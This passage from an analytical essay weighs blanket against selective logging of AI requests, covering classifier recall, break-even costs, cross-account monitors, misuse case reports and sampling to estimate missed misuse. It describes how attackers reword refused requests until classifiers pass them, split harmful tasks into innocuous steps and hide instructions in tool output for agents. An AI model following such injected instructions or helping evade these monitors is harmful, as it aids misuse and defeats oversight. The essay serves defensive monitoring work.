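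Storing a request costs far less than half a cent. If each request and answer takes up 10 kilobytes, and a gigabyte costs two cents a month to store, the whole log costs $600 a month. Long sessions with AI agents might need a hundred times the space, which would still cost only $60,000 a month. So the decision depends on the other parts of c. An expected benefit of $15 million a month is $180 million a year. If retention drove away customers worth more than that in annual profit, the provider should discard the unflagged traffic even if storage were free.

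The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost per request |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 cents |
| Recall of 94.8%, as in OpenAI's biology test | 0.26 cents |
| Recall of 80.6%, as in OpenAI's cyber test | 0.97 cents |
| Chance of averting harm falls from 5% to 0.5% | 0.05 cents |
| Loss averted rises from $100 million to $3 billion | 15 cents |
| Traffic grows tenfold and misuse does not | 0.05 cents |

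Plausible guesses about q and L change the result by a factor of hundreds, while the range of published recall figures changes it by less than a factor of four. A provider could therefore improve its estimate of recall and still not know whether a full log was worth having.

Blanket logging becomes harder to justify as traffic grows, because each added harmless request adds cost without any benefit. For the same reason, logging everything is easier to justify in a part of the traffic where misuse is more common. If a tenth of the requests contained two of the three missed operations, the break-even cost for that tenth would be about 3.3 cents.

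### How far the rule can be trusted

The value of m in the example depends on a strong assumption, that the classifier misses all ten requests of some operations and catches the others. If it instead had an independent 10% chance of missing each request, it would miss all ten in only one of every ten billion operations. The flagged log would then hold about nine requests from each operation, enough to start an investigation, and m would be practically zero. Longer operations would give the classifier even more chances to catch a request. In its account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI says it expects meaningful help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that it worries less about single failures for that reason.

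But the misses probably cluster. The cyber figures suggest that a case that gets past one check tends to get past the other, and someone who finds a reliable way to phrase one request can reuse it for the next. The classifier might also flag nothing in a campaign built from individually permissible steps. Astra's system card mentions this danger too. The true m is between zero and a tenth of all operations, and the case for a full log depends heavily on its value.

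The 5% for q is the product of the chances that somebody searches the log before the attack (say 50%), recognises the operation in it (20%) and is in a position to stop it (50%). If an attacker gets from request to damage in an afternoon, a slow review will start too late to prevent the harm. An attacker who needs months of advice to grow a pathogen leaves plenty of time for review, but a log that keeps only 30 days of requests may no longer contain the early ones.

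Recognition is the weakest step when nobody has a lead, for the reasons Axelsson gave. Stopping the person is also uncertain. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would be effective, since users can open several accounts. If q were 0.01%, the expected benefit over 30 days would fall to $30,000 and the break-even cost to a thousandth of a cent, which might not cover storage for long agent sessions. However, the rule leaves out a log's value after an attack, when it can help identify the attacker and correct the classifier. These benefits may be substantial, and they don't require anyone to read the log in time to prevent the attack.

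L is the least certain of all. It is the damage multiplied by the chance that the operation would have succeeded, so $100 million might mean a certain loss of that size or a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Insurers can estimate the first kind of loss from experience, but they have little experience of the second. OpenAI plans around scenarios, including an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model that can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. That is a reason to think L has risen, but it doesn't provide a way to measure L. Assuming a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic gives a break-even cost of 50 cents per request, which is more than almost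 any log would cost.

Unlikely disasters belong on both sides of the inequality, because counting an improbable pandemic but not an improbable theft of the logs biases the result toward logging everything. A store of 3 billion conversations is a target for thieves. A one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a theft that did $5 billion of damage would add $5 million to the expected monthly cost, a third of the expected benefit in the example.

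The choice also depends on whose losses are counted. Most of L falls on the public, and so does some of c, because users lose privacy whether or not they switch providers. A provider that counts only its own money will tend to underestimate both the benefit of the log and its harm to users, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The rule is therefore more useful for working out what someone must believe to justify blanket logging. A provider that puts the full cost of keeping a request at one cent needs an expected benefit above $30 million a month, or $10 million for each operation missed if there are three. If an operation typically causes a $100 million loss, logging has to prevent one in ten of those missed operations, and if the loss is $1 billion, one in a hundred is enough. One in ten looks optimistic when people search the log without leads, but one in a hundred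 seems possible, at least for slow operations.

### A lower threshold for logging than for blocking

The rule so far compares two extremes, storing only the requests the classifier flags and storing every request. But the classifier gives each request a score, so a provider can use one cut-off for storing requests and another for refusing them.

A wrongful block interrupts somebody's work, while a wrongly stored request sits unread in a log for a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the model's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If a wrongful block costs $1 and a wrongly stored request costs half a cent, the storage mistake is 200 times cheaper. If a block prevents the harm when the flag is right, but a log entry does so only 5% of the time, logging is also 20 times less useful. Under these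 assumptions, the provider should store a request at about a tenth of the probability of misuse at which it would refuse one.

In the running example, the provider might go on blocking at the existing threshold and log at one that catches 97% of misuse and 1% of harmless traffic. Those two rates are again invented. The log grows to about a million requests a day, and the provider loses one harmful request roughly every three days instead of one every day. Using the earlier values for q and L, and assuming that recovered operations rise in step with recovered requests, each widening of the log has its own break-even cost:

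| Step | Extra requests over 30 days | Missed operations recovered | Break-even cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% of harmless traffic to 1% | 27 million | 2.1 | 39 cents |
| From 1% to everything | 2.97 billion | 0.9 | 0.15 cents |

The first step is worth taking even if storing a request costs many times the half cent assumed above, the second only if storage costs less than a third of that half cent. Comparing blanket logging with the narrowest selective log therefore overstates the benefit of blanket logging, because a somewhat wider selective log would capture most of that benefit.

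How much missed misuse a lower threshold recovers depends on the shape of the classifier's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Axelsson pointed out that every such curve ends at the point where the detector flags everything, which for a log is blanket logging. He also showed that a randomised rule can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve, so a sensible detector should never fall below that line. A provider that keeps the flagged requests plus a random sample of the rest moves along the line towards blanket logging. To store 1% of harmless traffic, it would sample about 0.9% of its unflagged requests, which would raise recall from 90% to 90.1%. Lowering the threshold should do at least that well. It does far better if the missed requests score just under the blocking threshold, but little better than random sampling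 if the classifier scores them like harmless traffic.

Providers already have much of what they need for selective logging. OpenAI's two-stage monitor first tests broadly for subject matter, then decides more narrowly whether to block. A provider with such a system could store whatever the first stage flags and refuse only what the second confirms. It could also vary the threshold by account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk and gives its monitors more context about them. Bayes' rule supports varying the threshold, because the same suspicious score implies a higher probability of misuse when the account was already more likely to be misused.

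Separate thresholds also protect the log from decisions made for reasons unrelated to logging. Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks by about 85% to spare users needless interruptions. If it had logged only the conversations that triggered a fallback, its record of biology traffic would have shrunk by the same proportion and lost any real misuse near the old threshold.

Users who are wrongly blocked notice and complain, which gives a provider a reason to raise a blocking threshold that is too low. People whose harmless requests are logged usually don't know it, so a provider that sets its logging threshold too low won't learn of the mistake unless it checks what the extra entries contain.

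## What escapes a log that keeps only flagged requests?

In the simplest form of selective logging, the provider uses one classifier to decide which requests to refuse, and stores only those. When the classifier misses a harmful request, the model answers it and the provider discards the text. The log therefore contains failed attempts and false alarms, but not the requests that helped someone do harm.

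A log is most useful as a second safeguard that keeps a record of the misuse that blocking missed, which works only if the two fail on different requests. Setting the logging threshold below the blocking threshold captures requests that score just too low to be blocked. But if a harmful request scores like ordinary traffic, the model still answers it and the log keeps none of its content.

### Recall against people who adapt

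Published recall figures come from fixed test sets, but a person who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall misses one wording in ten. An attacker who keeps trying new wordings will fail nine times on average before one gets through. If that wording keeps working and the attacker uses it for 100 requests, the classifier flags 9 of their 109 requests, so its recall against them is about 8%. A selective log would hold the nine refused requests and none of the 100 answered ones, and it would hold no requests from an attacker who got the working wording from somebody else.

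Attackers do test safeguards in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests to learn which would get past a safeguard, then built a larger campaign on those that did.

Attackers can use refusals as feedback to reword a request until the blocking classifier allows it. If the provider uses the same classifier's score to decide what to log, that rewording may also keep the request out of the log. A separately trained classifier would probably select requests to log better than a lower threshold on the blocking classifier, provided it misses different requests. A classifier used only for logging also gives attackers no feedback, because the user receives the same answer whether or not the provider keeps a copy.

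Selective logging also affects how classifiers improve. Google uses what it learns from misuse cases to strengthen its classifiers and its model. A provider that keeps only flagged content learns mostly from misuse that its classifier already detects.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Some misuse needs no clever wording because each request is ordinary. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic called them "individually mundane". In another case, an app studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.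 The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

Bayes' rule shows why a classifier that judges each request separately can miss an attack spread over many requests. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability of an attack to about two in a million, which is far below any sensible threshold for flagging. But if an account sends 20 such requests, and each is independent evidence, the odds double 20 times. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the probability rises to about one half. A provider can combine this evidence only if it has kept some record of each request.

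Sometimes misuse is evident only when requests are read together, as with the network script and the later ransom demand. For such cases, Anthropic considers it "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it.

### A campaign of 20 requests

Suppose a campaign consists of 20 requests, and the classifier flags each with a probability of 30%. If its misses are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

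1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The provider will almost certainly notice something, but a selective log will contain only about 6 of the 20 requests. If the misses are fully correlated, the classifier flags either all 20 requests or none, and the chance that it flags any stays at 30%.

The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of all campaigns are easy to recognise and half are hard. The classifier flags 58% of requests in the easy campaigns and 2% in the hard ones, so average recall is still 30%.

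| How the misses fall | Chance of at least one flag | Average number of requests logged | Average number logged when there is a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.9% | 6 | 6 |
| Half the campaigns easy, half hard | 67% | 6 | 9 |
| Fully correlated | 30% | 6 | 20 |

All three classifiers have the same recall per request, and their logs contain the same number of harmful requests on average. A provider that knows only this recall therefore can't tell whether it misses almost no campaigns or 70% of them. The log is especially misleading with full correlation, because every campaign in it is complete and an investigator might conclude that the system records campaigns very well.

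When misses are independent, the log keeps the six requests that looked most suspicious, but these may not identify the target or explain the purpose. If the attacker spread the campaign over 20 accounts, the six flags would belong to six different accounts. In the running example, they would sit among about 100,000 false alarms a day, with nothing obvious to connect them.

### Monitors that judge many requests together

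Researchers have begun to build monitors that look for harm across a whole sequence of requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction was in a tool's output, such as an email the agent had opened.

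The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the hidden instructions. Monitors that judged the text sent to the agent scored only 0.52 on the hidden instructions. A provider that decides what to store by screening incoming text could therefore miss cases that are fairly obvious from the agent's actions.

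The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, starting when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ending when it completes the harmful goal. In one example, the window opens when the agent commits to sending a phishing email and closes about 40 messages later, when the agent mails the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window. Every monitor did poorly on split tasks.

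If a flag comes late, a provider that stored the whole conversation can still investigate, but one that starts storing only when the flag is raised may record little more than the aftermath. The results are only a rough guide to real traffic because a language model wrote much of the transcripts, including simulated tool output. The test also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a large provider could review.

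Monitors that read one conversation cannot detect a campaign spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a system for that problem. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the closest cluster of similar texts from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
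3. Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious texts, ranked by score, with duplicates removed.
4. If a request scores fairly high, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set amount, a language model reads the request alongside related earlier texts and decides whether to refuse it.

The last step is slow, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of traffic experiences almost no extra delay.

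Brown and colleagues mixed simulated cyberattacks into recorded harmless traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the system refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The new monitor could catch 85% of campaigns by wrongly refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to wrongly refuse 9% to catch the same share.

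These are real gains, but the test traffic contained far more misuse than a provider is likely to see. If the 100 million daily requests in the running example came in conversations of 20 requests each, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag about 74,000 harmless conversations a day. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic grows very large. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and a current model might judge the same evidence better.

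This design does not need a full log. It can keep moderately suspicious texts that no threshold would flag individually, and discard the least suspicious ones. It can therefore detect a campaign from several weak signals, but not one whose requests all look entirely ordinary.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to find distillation campaigns, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one, without using suspicion scores. Khilar assumed that payment details and network addresses no longer linked a campaign's accounts. Each week, the monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries as a numerical fingerprint and compares it with traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that have moved away from normal in the same direction.

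Khilar developed the monitor on about a million real user messages and then tested it on 17 later weeks. The simulated attacker controlled 50 accounts, each sending no more messages than a typical user. Three versions of the monitor caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of the weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In the development weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time caught such campaigns at most 1% of the time.

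The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and well calibrated. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. Detection also fell when the attacker tried to blend in. The monitor detects coordinated changes of topic, whatever their purpose. When a few harmless accounts worked through the same set of test questions, one version raised an alarm in about 80% of the development weeks.

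Nearly all the accounts flagged by the same version belonged to the attacker, but it found only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts in each campaign. To find the others, a provider would need records of accounts that nobody had flagged, though not necessarily the full text of their requests.

Khilar also uses a standard result from statistics to estimate how long detection takes. If α is the false-alarm probability a provider accepts, and D is the average strength of the evidence in one week of traffic, the best possible test needs on average about

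ln(1/α) / D weeks

For α = 1%, the numerator is about 4.6, so a campaign can be detected within a 30-day window (4.3 weeks) only if D is at least about 1.1. A campaign with half that D would take more than eight weeks to detect. The provider could retain the text for longer, or it could delete the text on schedule and keep a running total of the evidence, though it could then no longer check the text behind the earlier part of the total.

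More text doesn't always help a monitor. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a simulated bank-transfer task with conversations of different lengths. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, standard monitors rated harmless behaviour as more suspicious than malicious behaviour. Pramod and colleagues cite related work on an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that merely saw more history missed it, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. A monitor with a full log therefore still has to select from it or condense it.

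### What Anthropic's investigations relied on

Anthropic has published the most detailed reports of misuse across many accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and its operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms.

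Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It estimated from request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, a rate no human could sustain.

Those are metadata, and a provider can keep them without keeping prompts. But Anthropic also described the false identities, the sequence of tasks and the stolen material, and it could hardly have done so without content. Anthropic did not disclose in the report whether that content came from a full log or a flagged one, or how far back it went. The case shows that a provider can recognise a campaign by its volume when the individual requests look legitimate, but it does not show how much content the provider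 needed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One example prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Alone, the prompt could be ordinary office work, but its purpose becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

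Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, details of the infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the lab. So the content of the requests helped Anthropic recognise their purpose, but much of the evidence linking them came from metadata. This supports selective logging to some extent, since a provider could discard most prompts and still link many of the accounts.

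In one case from the September report, content would help even less. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. The requests came from real users with ordinary purposes. Khilar argues that if such traffic has the same statistical pattern as other users' traffic, no monitor that sees only the queries can separate the two, even if it stores every prompt. In the largest campaign, by contrast, Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and added the same instruction to its requests. According to Khilar, Anthropic was able to link the accounts because of that repeated text.

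In a biology case in the September report, one flagged request led Anthropic to discover a platform serving dozens of researchers in regions where it does not offer its models. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

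A selective log would have kept the request that started the investigation. But the platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service, which hid its users' content from Anthropic. Some of what Anthropic learned came from the developers' own use of Claude outside that service. They had asked for help with code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, which they presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A biology classifier probably wouldn't have flagged much of that work, so the rest of the case seems to have depended on content that selective logging could have lost.

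Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. A provider could hardly do this with flagged requests alone, because classifiers had, by design, let through some of the most concerning work. The search also shows a drawback of broader logging, since most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

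In its report, Anthropic calls data retention a source of "rudimentary observability" and treats it as necessary for providing advanced biology capabilities safely. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion because its own retention rule was under dispute when it published the report. Only one of the misuse cases, which involved distillation, concerned its Fable or Mythos models. The cases therefore illustrate the value of records Anthropic was already keeping for other models, not of the stricter rule it introduced in June. They also include only operations that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many left too little evidence to find.

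Even a blanket log covers only one provider. According to CyberScoop, an advisory from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleges that Chinese companies engaged in large-scale distillation route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The dating-app studio likewise used several AI companies' models, each for a separate job. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which could investigate only if they had kept their own records.

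### Fuller logging after a first flag

Selective logging can avoid many of these objections if the provider stores everything an account sends after its first flag. In the 20-request example with independent misses, the first flag comes on average at about the third request, so the log contains nearly 18 of the 20 requests instead of 6.

The table shows how this works for different campaigns. The chance of a flag is 30% per request throughout.

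| Campaign of 20 requests | Average number stored if the provider keeps flagged requests only | Average number stored if it keeps everything from the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| One account, independent misses | 6 | 17.7 |
| Five accounts with four requests each, independent misses | 6 | 11.1 |
| Twenty accounts with one request each, independent misses | 6 | 6 |
| One account, fully correlated misses | 6 | 6 |

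The rule works well when an attacker stays on one account and the classifier recognises at least some of the requests. It helps less as the campaign spreads across more accounts, because each account needs its own flag. With five accounts, each has about a one in four chance of never being flagged. If the classifier's misses are fully correlated, the rule adds nothing, because the classifier flags either all 20 requests or none.

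Bans can also restart the wait for a first flag, because a banned user can return on a new account. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator was back within days, and later used subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic looks for connected accounts after such bans, so a flag on one account can in principle start fuller logging on another that has not been flagged. How well this works depends on the metadata that links the accounts.

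False alarms make the rule less selective. At the running example's false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless account that sends 20 requests a month has a 2% chance of triggering full logging that month. An account that sends 1,000 has a 63% chance, so most busy business customers would soon be under something close to blanket logging. In practice, false alarms cluster rather than occur at random, as this calculation assumes. Clustering would spare many accounts but put virologists and security researchers under lasting observation because of their work.

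If the provider waited for a third flag before logging everything, the busy harmless account's chance of triggering full logging would fall from 63% to about 8%. But the third flag in the example campaign comes on average at the tenth request, so the log would hold about 13 of the campaign's 20 requests, including the two flagged earlier. The provider could also end full logging after a few weeks without further flags. An attacker who pauses would benefit from that too, but if full logging never ended, the number of fully logged accounts would only grow.

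The largest loss is the activity before the flag, which may show who the targets are or how someone first got around the safeguards. A provider could keep all traffic for a day or two and save an account's recent history when the account is flagged. This short form of blanket logging would suit fast attacks, such as an intrusion Anthropic describes in which the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. It would be much less useful in the case of the bird flu researcher in the same report, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

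A sudden rise in volume, a payment card shared by many accounts or a warning from a victim could also trigger fuller logging, without relying on the classifier that blocks requests. None of these signals depends on recognising harmful text, and the espionage case suggests that such signals can work. But stolen credentials complicate any such trigger. In one case, an attacker used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Full logging on that key could also have captured the prompts of the company's own staff, who had done nothing suspicious.

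### Scores and summaries instead of content

A provider can also keep some information about every request without keeping its text. In the earlier example of 20 weakly suspicious requests, it could add up the evidence as each request arrived and store only the total. For an account that sends one request a day, the total would preserve evidence for much longer than a 30-day log would.

Such totals are flawed because they count each request as new evidence. A security engineer who sends 20 versions of the same harmless question would have as high a total as someone who took 20 separate steps towards an attack, and without the text, nobody at the provider could tell the two apart. Totals also don't help when the classifier misclassifies requests as ordinary, because 20 low scores still add up to a low total.

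Short summaries preserve more. If a model records that an account asked for a script to find a network flaw and later for a letter demanding payment, a monitor can connect the two requests. The findings on long conversations suggest that a monitor might judge a good summary more reliably than a full transcript. Khilar's topic fingerprints are another kind of summary, and they were enough to find some campaigns that monitors of single accounts missed.

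But a model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. A summary of Alibaba's requests would probably have described the coding task and left out the repeated instruction that helped link the accounts. A provider could also store a digital fingerprint of each prompt's exact wording, but only if it had anticipated the need. A later re-scan with a better classifier could not recover details that the earlier model had left out.

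More detailed summaries preserve more information but protect privacy less. A sentence recording that somebody asked about treatment for a particular disease may be as sensitive as the original question. Leaving out names and places would reduce that risk, but investigators sometimes need those details. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that one suspected Russian espionage group had targeted. A summary such as "asked for help scanning a government mail server" might have revealed the attack without identifying any of the targets.

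## How can a provider find out what its classifier missed?

The calculations so far assumed that the classifier's recall was known. In practice a provider has to measure it, and cannot do so from flagged requests alone. A provider that uses selective logging can read those requests and count the misuse it caught, but it has already discarded the misuse it missed. In the hypothetical day of 1,000 requests, the log held 65 requests, 16 of them misuse. It would have held the same 65 whether the classifier had missed 4 cases, for a recall of 80%, or 400, for a recall under 4%.

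A detector can therefore look excellent to anyone who checks only its flags. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for chatbot replies that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claims to have emotions. Human review confirmed 96.6% of the best detector's flags on one set of conversations linked to delusions, but it covered only flagged replies and so gave no estimate of recall. On a separate test set that also included unflagged replies, the detector's recall was 76%.

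### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Doctors seldom perform a biopsy on someone whose screening test looks normal, so they have few chances to discover disease that the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people screened for cancer:

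| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 applies the cancer rates among biopsied patients to the other patients with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which gives 50 among all 400. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

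The result depends heavily on a handful of cases. The corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered that to 70%. Researchers can also easily overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

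A selective log keeps no record of the exchanges the classifier passed, so it is like a study in which nobody with a normal scan gets a biopsy. The correction then has no checked negatives from which to estimate the total number of misses. Misses discovered through victims can't replace them, because the correction assumes that only the test result influenced who got checked, and investigators look at a victim's case because harm has already occurred.

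Machine-learning researchers call a related problem selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, an example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can observe whether a defendant turns up for trial only if it releases them.

Statisticians often correct for missing data by giving more weight to the known cases that most resemble the unknown ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such standard methods often fail here, even when the records include everything relevant. These methods can't help with a kind of case that never gets a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range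 of possible answers for when decision-makers may have acted on information missing from the records, and a single answer only under further assumptions. For the log with 16 confirmed cases and 935 discarded requests, the range for recall is 1.7% to 100%.

Retraining on a selective log can preserve the classifier's blind spots. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests of a familiar type and 1,000 of a new type, and the classifier catches 95% of the familiar ones and 5% of the new ones. The log then contains 950 familiar cases and 50 new ones. A retrained classifier that caught every familiar case and no new ones would catch 95% of the logged cases but only 50% of all 2,000 harmful requests, the same share as the original classifier.

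*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this effect for a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcomes of only the reports they decide to pursue. When tested on all reports, models trained only on those outcomes did worse than models trained on every outcome.

### Checking a sample of unflagged requests

A provider can get round this problem by keeping a random sample of what the classifier let through, much as some network operators inspect a fraction of their packets. Someone then labels the sampled requests, and the provider weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. If kᵢ is the probability of keeping request i, and yᵢ is 1 for misuse and 0 for anything else, the estimated total of misuse is

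M = Σ yᵢ / kᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled requests. A harmful request that had a 1-in-200 chance of selection counts as 200.

This works well for a common harm. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day and wants to know how much fraud its classifier misses:

| | Requests | Share labelled | Number labelled | Fraud found | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
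| Unflagged | 990,000 | 0.5% | 4,950 | 20 | 4,000 |

The estimated recall is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Without the weights, it would be 600 out of 620, or 97%. Because the sample contains only 20 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 71%, but even this rough estimate would change the provider's view of its classifier. The review takes about 100 hours at a minute per request.

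Such a sample is easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a classifier to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People read 361 of the 34,987 posts that the classifier had not flagged and found six disclosures. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. A false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the classifier missed. The sample implies that the classifier missed about 580 posts. If it had correctly flagged 2,000 others, it would have missed more than a fifth of all disclosures.

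Anthropic has used an AI model as the labeller. *Clio* (2024), which describes the company's tool for finding patterns in conversations, reports that a model scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Researchers then compared the average score for each topic with how often the safety classifiers had flagged it. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic could not have found these gaps in a log of only flagged conversations. However, it treated the model's scores as correct, so the comparison could not reveal anything that both the model and the classifiers missed.

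### The limit for the rarest harms

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that 0.04% of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models involved self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, a random sample of a million prompts would contain about 400 cases involving self-harm and 170 with hateful threats, which is more than enough for an estimate.

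The catastrophic misuse in the running example is thousands of times rarer. As calculated earlier, a 1% sample includes a missed request only about once every 100 days, among about 100 million sampled requests.

A provider will therefore usually find nothing, and it needs to know how much reassurance to take from that. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" works because, if the true rate is x, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − x)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−xn), which falls to 5% when xn is about 3.

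The next table applies the rule to the 1% sample, assuming the provider labels every sampled request correctly, finds no misses and catches nine harmful requests a day.

| Days of sampling | Unflagged requests labelled | Upper limit on misses per day | Lowest recall consistent with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 300 | 3% |
| 30 | 30 million | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 million | 3 | 75% |
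| 300 | 300 million | 1 | 90% |

To show that at most one unflagged request in 100 million is catastrophic, the provider needs to label about 300 million requests and find no catastrophic ones. If recall were 90%, the provider should expect about three catastrophic requests in that sample and would have only a 5% chance of finding none. If recall were 99%, the chance of finding none would be about 74%. Sampling for 300 days also gives an average over that whole period, during which attackers will have changed their methods and the provider has probably replaced its classifier.

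Blanket logging shortens the wait, since a full log accumulates 300 million requests in about three days. Labelling them is harder. People reading one request a minute would need 5 million hours, so an AI model would have to do most of the work, and its errors would swamp the result. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula for this effect, based on their work at Pinterest. With θ for the true rate of violations, r for the labeller's recall and f for its false-positive rate,

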